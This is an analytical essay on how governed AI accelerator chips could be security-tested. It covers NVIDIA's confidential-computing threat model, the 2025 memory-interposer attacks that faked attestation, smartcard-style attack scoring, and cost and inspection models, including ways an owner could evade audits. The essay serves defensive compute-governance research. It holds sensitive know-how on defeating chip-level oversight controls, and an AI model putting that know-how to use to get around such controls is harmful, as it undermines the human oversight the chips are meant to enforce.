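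Those promises concern software. An attacker with an ion beam machine would go for the fuses or the wires that carry the key, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" as within scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside it. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100. The paper's example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records what passes between them. NVIDIA says it aims to stop interposers on the server's memory, or on the PCIe connection between processor and GPU, from leaking data or code.

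They don't define where "basic" ends, and a voltage glitch or a laser attack could reasonably count as basic or not. Without a score or a budget, a customer can't tell whether a new attack has broken NVIDIA's promise or falls outside it.

NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, in a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s, to improve performance. This mode still encrypts data between the GPUs and the main processor, but someone who could tap NVLink would see unencrypted traffic. Blackwell servers can encrypt NVLink between up to eight GPUs.

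The host controls the protection, which is a bigger problem for governance. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can switch the H100's confidential mode on or off. NVIDIA also disables JTAG, a debugging port, when the mode is on. These choices suit a cloud customer, who can ask for an attestation and refuse to send data to a GPU in the wrong mode. But they don't constrain an owner who has no outside customer and wants to run their own model without restrictions. The threat model also excludes denial of service, so an owner can cut off a chip's reports without violating any of its security guarantees.

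NVIDIA's documentation from November 2026 describes three kinds of deployment, in which the tenant controls a whole server, a virtual machine or a container (a packaged application). All three protect the tenant. When the tenant controls the whole server, NVIDIA treats the tenant's administrators as trusted. A company that owns its servers and trains its own models would be both tenant and infrastructure owner, so the likely attacker would be inside the trust boundary.

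NVIDIA's promotional claims go further than its threat model, which excludes sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA writes that companies which license out their models need cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract the models, even on hardware the companies don't control. It offers "absolute IP protection from the host", including on private infrastructure. But a customer who runs the server on its own premises can open it, and may have a strong reason to copy the model.

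Outsiders have trouble checking the design, a problem smartcard evaluators don't have with the products they test. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered and incomplete public information, and cites scarce specifications and proprietary components as obstacles.

### The 2025 attacks on server memory

To provide confidential computing, an NVIDIA GPU needs a main processor with a trusted execution environment, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The GPU relies on that processor to protect data in the server's ordinary memory. In 2025 researchers showed that cheap equipment could defeat the processor's protection.

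Two independent groups developed the first attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used interposers on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Only weeks later, in October, The Hacker News (2025) reported a third attack, TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company. It worked on servers with DDR5, the newer type. SecurityWeek explained that this mattered because DDR5 servers run the latest Intel and AMD protections, on which NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing depends.

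Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out the *TEE.fail* attack with equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas an earlier estimate for a similar set-up was about $170,000. They say a computer hobbyist could do the work with second-hand parts. They extracted the attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and had a trusted status. With such a key, they could sign a false report stating that any computer was a protected one. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a recent feature meant to hide its encrypted memory.

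The researchers presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, without opening the GPU or extracting NVIDIA's key. Combined with the false report from the main processor, this let them pass NVIDIA's check while running work with no protection. The GPU's certificate was genuine and its signature was correct, but the check didn't establish that this GPU was doing the work.

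That result is serious for anyone who wants to rely on a chip's reports about itself. A remote checker had to trust two components and the connection between them, so the owner didn't need to defeat the best-protected component. A laboratory that tested only the GPU, even at AVA_VAN.5, would have had no reason to look at the server's memory.

The underlying weakness was that the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some security to protect up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions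 inside the processor.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigation because such attacks were out of scope. The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

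Intel and AMD have a fair argument for excluding physical attacks. They designed these protections for data centres where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines, and a customer who distrusts the operator's staff is still protected from the staff's software. Encryption that resists replay and repetition across a terabyte of memory is also hard to engineer, and most customers would rather have the speed. But the exclusion leaves a gap in NVIDIA's position. Two months before TEE.fail, NVIDIA's white paper had listed memory interposers as a basic attack that should not leak data, yet NVIDIA relied on Intel and AMD to protect the server's main memory, and neither company promises to stop that attack.

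Calling an attack out of scope also doesn't measure its difficulty, but ENISA's scoring rules for security boxes allow a rough, unofficial estimate. The attack scores 15 + 13 = 28 if several experts needed over a month to find it, one expert would need up to a month to repeat it, and each phase used one working server and standard equipment. That is well short of the 35 points for resistance to high attack potential, even though these assumptions are generous to the vendors, since the researchers think hobbyists could manage the attack.

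The researchers suggest that users verify where a server is, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. Several blockchain networks have begun to do this. These checks work when a trustworthy operator controls the building and can vouch for the hardware. If the building belongs to the person the chip is supposed to restrain, knowing the chip's location doesn't help much unless someone else also guards or inspects it.

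### Security blocks that a laboratory could evaluate separately

A full smartcard evaluation of an entire accelerator would take a great deal of work, and most of the chip does arithmetic that involves no secrets. A vendor could instead put its keys and start-up checks in a small block called a root of trust, and have a laboratory attack that block. NVIDIA's Vera module and Amazon's Nitro engine are already going through FIPS validation as separate security components, although FIPS testing would not have the laboratory search freely for attacks on them.

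Two open-source projects offer designs for such a block. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs. A manufacturer builds it into the same piece of silicon as the main processor. It gives the chip an identity and records which firmware the chip started with, so that an outsider can check. OpenTitan, which the non-profit lowRISC runs with Google and other partners, has designs for both a separate security chip and a block inside a larger one. Its designers added defences against side channels and fault injection.

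Open designs would remove one of the obstacles NVIDIA's outside reviewers met, because anyone could read the circuit descriptions, look for mistakes and publish what they found without a non-disclosure agreement. Several companies using the same block could also share the cost of a deep evaluation. But an error in a shared block would affect all of them at once, as Infineon's library flaws did. Common Criteria evaluators would also give the designs no points for secrecy.

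A review of the source code doesn't measure how much a block leaks or how easily a laser disturbs it. Both depend on the layout of the finished circuits, the manufacturing process and the power supply around them. Two companies could build the same version of Caliptra and get chips that differ in their resistance to attack. Similarly, a certificate for a standalone OpenTitan chip would not cover a copy inside an accelerator. The laboratory would have to attack samples of each finished product, though it could reuse much of its work on the design.

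The root-of-trust block also depends on the rest of the accelerator to carry out its decisions. If the block rejects a piece of firmware, it has to send a signal that stops the main processor from running it. An attacker who can disturb that signal may not need any of the keys inside the block. Similarly, the block might store a usage limit securely while circuits elsewhere on the chip count the usage and enforce the cut-off. A useful evaluation would have to include those circuits and the signals between them and the block.

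## Testing a governed AI chip

Researchers who propose governed AI chips have written much more about how to build the protection than about how to test it. Some suggest adapting FIPS 140, others suggest paying people to attack the chips, and the main US bill on the subject requires no physical test. The right test depends on what the chip has to do, because a chip that only reports on its owner needs less protection than one that must stop working when the owner breaks a rule.

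### How much protection the proposals require

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence, as with a software subscription. CNAS warned that commercial versions of this technology are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

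CNAS would add physical protection in stages. Tamper evidence would come first, because it could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. Later generations would move towards "tamper-proofing", which would make inspections less important. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop all this. Its summary mentions neither FIPS 140 nor Common Criteria. Instead, it recommends that the US government's cybersecurity agency run bug bounties and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a product with permission, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing AI chips.

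A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a second processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing this "guarantee processor" in an enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

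Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the enclosure chips need depends on their purpose. If developers only have to prove what they have already done with their chips, tamper evidence is sufficient, provided nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the chips must also obey rules in future, the enclosure has to disable them before an attacker can get around those rules, because tamper evidence won't deter an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly.

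Petrie and Aarne suggest certifying the guarantee processor through a process similar to FIPS 140-3. But they think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and they find it difficult to estimate the cost per device of doing so. A FIPS certificate would not provide that estimate, because laboratories don't have to measure an attacker's costs even at Level 4.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also starts from FIPS. It suggests routine audits against "FIPS-inspired standards", and requirements similar to FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4 with additions for side channels and high-performance chips. The side-channel addition would be valuable because FIPS certification does not currently require measuring leakage. But the new standard should not copy the Level 3 coating test's ban on drilling and grinding.

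*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different design, which spreads the lock across the whole chip in thousands of small security blocks. Each block controls an essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data, and has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops until the block receives a new signed licence. The block checks the signature with a public key, so in the main design it contains no secret worth stealing. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100.

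Petrie wants the design to withstand attack by a covert private project with a $1 billion budget and, more ambitiously, by a state. To check the chips, Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that no useful computation can bypass the blocks, and imaging sample chips to detect changes made in the factory. Petrie also recommends certified security modules for the authority that signs the licences, but names no certification scheme for the blocks themselves.

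### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against AI chip smuggling, has much weaker physical requirements than the research proposals. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval it needed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the chip bill had changed little in the negotiations. But the final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

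*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for verifying whether they have been illegally diverted. The definition includes periodic audits at the customer's site, statements from a reliable company that it can account for every chip, and location checks over a network. An exporter might therefore comply without changing its hardware.

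Huizenga's amendment also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. It does not apply to chips inside the United States. The amendment may help against smuggling, but it would not produce a chip that enforces rules on its owner.

It would, however, produce some useful research. Within two years, the department would have to assess how easily someone could tamper with stronger mechanisms and what it would cost to do so "at-scale". Smartcard evaluations do not estimate that cost. But the department might have few resources for the work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee approved in March would cost $12 million up to 2031. That would pay for ten employees to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters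 and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention laboratory tests.

Even a location check depends on physical security. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay before the reply arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server. But if someone extracted the key that proves the chip's identity, a computer in the approved country could reply in place of a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

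### An owner with thousands of chips

A card thief usually has one or a few cards and has to use them before the bank cancels them. The owner of an AI data centre can buy chips legally and work on them in a private building for years. If an experiment destroys a chip, the owner can take another from the rack.

The owner also needs an attack that works again and again at a reasonable cost. One bank card can be worth stealing, but one unrestricted accelerator is of little use to someone who wants to train a leading AI model. Meta used 16,000 H100s for one version of Llama 3. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that someone who wants to steal a model may need to break only one device that holds a copy.

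Large-scale tampering is plausible. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. These assembly lines show that people will set up production lines to modify chips when the chips are valuable enough, although the workers did not have to defeat a tamper-detecting enclosure.

How far an owner will go depends partly on whether they mind getting caught. A company that wants to cheat secretly has to limit the work to a few trusted employees, because anyone involved could report it. But Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of people were involved when Volkswagen secretly modified its cars to pass emissions tests. They think a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret project, or thousands if it had openly abandoned an agreement.

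A state may also have helped design the chip it later attacks. If two countries develop a governed chip together, each could try to hide a weakness in it that only its own engineers know about, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can get through. Smartcard laboratories are not set up for this, because they receive design documents from a developer who wants the chip to be secure, even if that developer also wants to pass quickly.

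### An illustration with 10,000 chips

The attacks and costs in this illustration are invented, and only the points come from ENISA's smartcard table. The target is the governance block, the part of the accelerator that holds its keys and checks its licence. The owner has 10,000 chips, the size of the larger smuggled shipments, according to a researcher quoted by Transformer.

In one version of the chip, the owner has to modify the circuits of every governance block with an ion beam machine to unlock it. In the other, all the chips share a secret, and anyone who extracts it can unlock them all. The shared secret is much better protected, so finding the attack takes more time, more equipment and a leak of design information that only a few people have.

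| Factor | Modification: finding | Modification: repeating | Shared secret: finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 (over one month) | 4 (under one week) | 6 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 7 (multiple expert) | 4 (expert) | 7 (multiple expert) |
| Knowledge | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 9 (Critical+) |
| Access | 1 (under 30 samples) | 0 (under 10 samples) | 3 (over 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) | 7 (multiple bespoke) |
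| Open samples | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 32 |

The modification scores 18 + 14 = 32. The shared-secret attack also scores 32, all for finding the attack, because repeating it adds no points once the secret is known. Both scores exceed the 31 points needed for AVA_VAN.5, so either chip could pass.

If the secret had been as easy to extract as the modification was to develop, the attack would have scored only 18 and the chip would have failed. But a chip with a shared secret can still pass if the secret is hard enough to extract, and nine of its points depend on information staying confidential. A state with an informant at the chip designer might get that information easily.

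To compare the outcomes, suppose that:

- a chip costs $30,000
- finding either attack costs $20 million
- each attempt at the modification takes 25 hours, at $500 an hour for the machine and $300 for labour, or $20,000 in total
- a failed attempt ruins the chip
- using the shared secret costs $10 of labour per chip

The average cost of each chip successfully modified is then

cost = F / (p × N) + (r + (1 − p) × c) / p

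where F is the cost of finding the attack, N the number of chips attempted, p the proportion of attempts that succeed, r the cost of an attempt and c the price of a chip.

| Attack | Score | Chips unlocked | Total cost | Cost per unlocked chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | 32 | 10,000 | $20.1 million | $2,010 |
| Modification, 80% succeed | 32 | 8,000 | $280 million | $35,000 |
| Modification, 20% succeed | 32 | 2,000 | $460 million | $230,000 |

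These totals include the ruined chips but not the purchase price of the others. The success rate does not change the score here, because at 20% the attacker needs an average of five chips and 125 hours per success, which still counts as fewer than ten samples and less than a week.

A company would probably use the shared secret, which adds less than 7% to the price of a chip. It would have little reason to modify chips at $35,000 each if it could buy unrestricted ones for $30,000. A state that could not buy chips at any price might still find modification worthwhile. Modifying the chips would take 250,000 machine hours, or a year on 50 machines running 5,000 hours each. The $280 million cost is less than a third of the budget of Petrie's billion-dollar private project.

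The "high" band has no upper limit, so a reader of the certificate cannot tell whether a skilled laboratory with a few million dollars could break the chip or only a state could. Publishing the points would not reveal much more. Suppose a chip has 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks and the attacker has to disable half of them, at 15 minutes each. That takes 1,250 hours and costs $1 million per chip at the same hourly rates, 50 times as much as the modification above. The smartcard table would give this attack only four more points than that modification for the time needed to repeat it.

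The success rate could matter even more than the hours. If each of the 5,000 edits has a 99.9% chance of leaving the surrounding circuits intact, fewer than 1% of the chips will survive all of them. With a 99.99% chance, about 61% will. A laboratory could try a few hundred edits on sample chips to roughly estimate the failure rate. That estimate would be more useful to a government than an AVA_VAN grade.

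Petrie argues that the most common ion beam machines are not precise enough to edit the circuits of current accelerators. That may be true, but ion beam machines have improved before, and the laboratory should also look for attacks that don't require editing the circuits. Thousands of copies of one block all share the same mistake, so if one electrical disturbance made every block accept a false licence, the number of blocks would offer no protection. Petrie would therefore vary the timing of the checks and include several different block designs.

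An evaluation of a governed chip should give separate estimates of the cost of finding an attack, the cost of repeating it and the proportion of chips that survive it. Smartcard evaluators already gather some of this information when they score an attack. The estimates would be rough, but a government could compare them with the number of chips it is worried about and what those chips are worth to their owner.

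### When inspection makes tamper evidence enough

Tamper evidence costs less than tamper response and doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. It is also well suited to detecting large-scale tampering, because an owner who alters many chips gives an inspector many chances to notice.

If the owner has tampered with 1,000 of the 10,000 chips and an inspector examines 30 at random, the probability that all 30 are untouched is about 0.9^30, or 4%. If the owner has altered only ten chips, the same inspection will miss them 97% of the time, and the inspector would have to examine about 2,600 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one. Tamper evidence therefore protects well against secret training on thousands of altered chips, but poorly against the theft of a model from a single device.

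These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip they examine. If a careful repair fools the inspector half the time, the chance of missing all 1,000 altered chips rises from 4% to 21%. The FIPS test for seals is too lenient for this purpose, because testers are not allowed to add new material to hide the marks they leave. A laboratory testing seals for governed chips should let its testers make the best repair they can, then measure how often trained inspectors notice the tampering.

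The owner can also try to manipulate the inspection. Petrie and Aarne expect that a cheating company might report altered chips as lost, so inspectors would have to treat a large number of missing chips as a violation. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give an owner time to move incriminating hardware. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because the calculation above works only if the inspector chooses the chips and the owner cannot swap them first.

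Inspections must also lead to a penalty that the owner fears. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days, so an owner who tampered with chips just after an annual inspection could complete six such training runs before the next one. That delay may be acceptable if the purpose is to deter a company that would face ruinous fines, but not if the training run itself would be disastrous.

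Tamper evidence has no value if the owner does not care about being caught. A state could expel the inspectors, and smugglers will never let them in. In those cases the chip has to disable itself before the attacker reaches anything useful, and the laboratory has to test whether it does.

### Four ways to test the chip

Each of the existing schemes could cover part of the testing. The fourth option in the table is standing adversarial testing, in which government laboratories or members of the public keep attacking the chip for as long as people use it.

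| | FIPS conformance | Smartcard-style evaluation | Security-box evaluation | Standing adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Fixed tests, with freer attacks on the enclosure at Level 4 | Open-ended attacks on the silicon, usually for a few person-months | Open-ended attacks on the enclosure, boards and chips | Limited mainly by money and skill |
| Repeatability | High | Moderate, helped by shared scoring examples | Lower, because the guidance is less developed | Low |
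| Speed | Almost two and a half years for the H100 | Months for a small chip, with some reuse for later versions | New physical tests when the enclosure changes | Can begin before release and continue afterwards |
| Secrecy | Public rules, brief public results | Confidential methods and scores | Confidential results | Secret in a government laboratory, public in an open challenge |
| Trust between rival states | Low, since the US and Canada run it | Low, since outsiders cannot see the evidence | Low, for the same reason | Each state can trust its own team |

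FIPS conformance testing is most useful for the security module that holds the private keys used to sign licences, rather than for the accelerator. Petrie notes that a thief who stole these keys could issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch. An evaluation of the accelerator chip would not cover this shared secret. The module can stay in a guarded building, under an owner who wants to protect the keys, which is the situation FIPS was designed for. Petrie would also require several parties to approve each use of the keys, and would give different batches of chips different keys.

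A FIPS laboratory could also check the governance block's cryptography and confirm that key erasure works as the vendor describes. These checks are easy to repeat on each new chip generation, but they are a poor way to find out whether the owner can bypass the block.

The smartcard method is the best existing one for that job, because the evaluators would attack the silicon itself. A manufacturer that used the same block every year could reuse the analysis of the block's logic, but the laboratory would still have to attack each new version of the chip.

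Smartcard laboratories would need to drop some assumptions that suit bank cards. They should not rate a chip as harder to attack because the attack takes 100 samples if the attacker owns 10,000 chips. They should also give little credit for keeping the design secret if a state might have an informant or if the designers plan to publish everything. The result should include the cost of repeating the attack thousands of times.

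Security-box evaluation suits a different design, in which one enclosure surrounds a server tray or an entire rack. Petrie and Aarne think large enclosures would probably be quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. They could also go around chips already in use. The European rules already cover attacks on the enclosure and the boards inside it. But an attacker who opens one enclosure reaches all the accelerators inside, so the score should somehow be divided among them. The current rules don't provide for this.

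Ongoing adversarial testing most closely resembles the real threat. A government laboratory can spend years on one product, use classified techniques unknown to commercial laboratories, and keep testing after the chips have been sold. Petrie and Aarne, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for developing leading AI models until 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The EUCLEAK vulnerability went unnoticed for far longer than that, so a single evaluation before release is not enough.

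An open challenge brings in people with different ideas. Petrie and Aarne cite Raspberry Pi's challenge for its RP2350 chip, which led to a published laser attack using low-cost equipment. A public prize also lets buyers see how long the chip survived and which attacks worked, which a confidential report does not.

Results from either kind of adversarial testing are hard to compare from one year to the next, because a chip may survive because it is strong or because the best attackers were busy. A prize also has to outweigh what the finder could gain by keeping the flaw secret. At the illustration's prices, 10,000 chips are worth $300 million, so a $100,000 bounty will not persuade someone who could sell the flaw to the chips' owner. It might still attract academics, who want to publish and have no such buyer.

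Governments have a similar conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that finds a way to unlock the chips may prefer to save it for its own use or to use it against a rival's data centre. If two rival states rely on the same chip to check each other, neither can assume the other will report what it finds.

The states could reduce the problem by testing separately. Each would choose chips at random after manufacture and test them in its own laboratory to decide whether they were secure enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips, which would help each side look for hidden changes. Neither state would have to reveal its methods or trust a foreign certificate. However, both would be giving sample chips to the people most likely to misuse them, so the design could not depend on secrecy and would have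 to remain secure after a hostile state had studied it thoroughly.

A flaw found after release will often be in circuits that nobody can change, so the authority that controls the chips needs to decide how it will respond to such flaws before testing starts. It could inspect the affected data centres more often, issue shorter licences or require owners to replace the chips.

### Packaging, laboratories and the size of the job

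Many smartcard laboratory techniques were developed for small, low-power chips. A modern accelerator combines several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in one package, connected by another layer of wiring. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features, more metal layers and complex packaging can make it harder for attackers to find their target and for defenders to find a hidden alteration. If a laboratory fails to reach the governance block, an evaluator could mistake the laboratory's inexperience with such a complex package for good protection.

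Heat also makes the enclosure harder to secure. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure must let air, liquid or heat through without giving an attacker an opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, or exchanging heat between two liquid circuits at the enclosure's boundary. A laboratory would have to attack these parts while the accelerator was running at full power, since a sensor that works on a cold, idle chip might fail on a hot one.

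Laboratories would also have to test how often the protection goes off by mistake. If false alarms disabled 1% of accelerators each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 1,000 a year, worth $30 million at the illustration's prices. Owners would demand less sensitive sensors, which could help attackers. The protection would also conflict with ordinary repairs, because a technician cannot fix a part inside an enclosure that must never be opened. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

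The samples alone could be expensive. A hundred smartcard chips cost a laboratory little, but 100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. The manufacturer could supply small test chips that contain only the governance block and are made with the same process as the full accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reconfigurable chips if AI chip designers won't cooperate. The laboratory could practise cheaply on either kind of chip, but it would still need some finished accelerators because the package and power supply also affect the result.

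Skilled evaluators may be harder to find than sample chips. Those who know smartcards would need time to learn about accelerators, and O'Gara and colleagues found that much of the published research on hardware security concerns other threats and simpler devices. A government that wanted to test a new accelerator every year would probably have to pay for a permanent team, because a commercial laboratory has little reason to train specialists for one or two customers.

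Nobody could examine all 80 billion transistors of an H100 as closely as a smartcard laboratory examines a small security chip. But testing only the governance block would miss any route around it. Petrie's layout audit is meant to find such routes by checking that every path for computation and data passes through several security blocks. The audit would take more work than testing the governance block alone, but much less than fully evaluating the accelerator.

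Petrie and Aarne propose a design that would further reduce what the laboratory has to test. It puts the guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator, possibly by replacing the part that connects the accelerator to the network. The laboratory could then concentrate on that entry point and the enclosure around it, without trusting the accelerator's internal circuits. The laboratory would still need to confirm that no other path exists. In a current NVIDIA rack, for example, the GPUs also exchange data through NVLink, which does not pass through the network controller.
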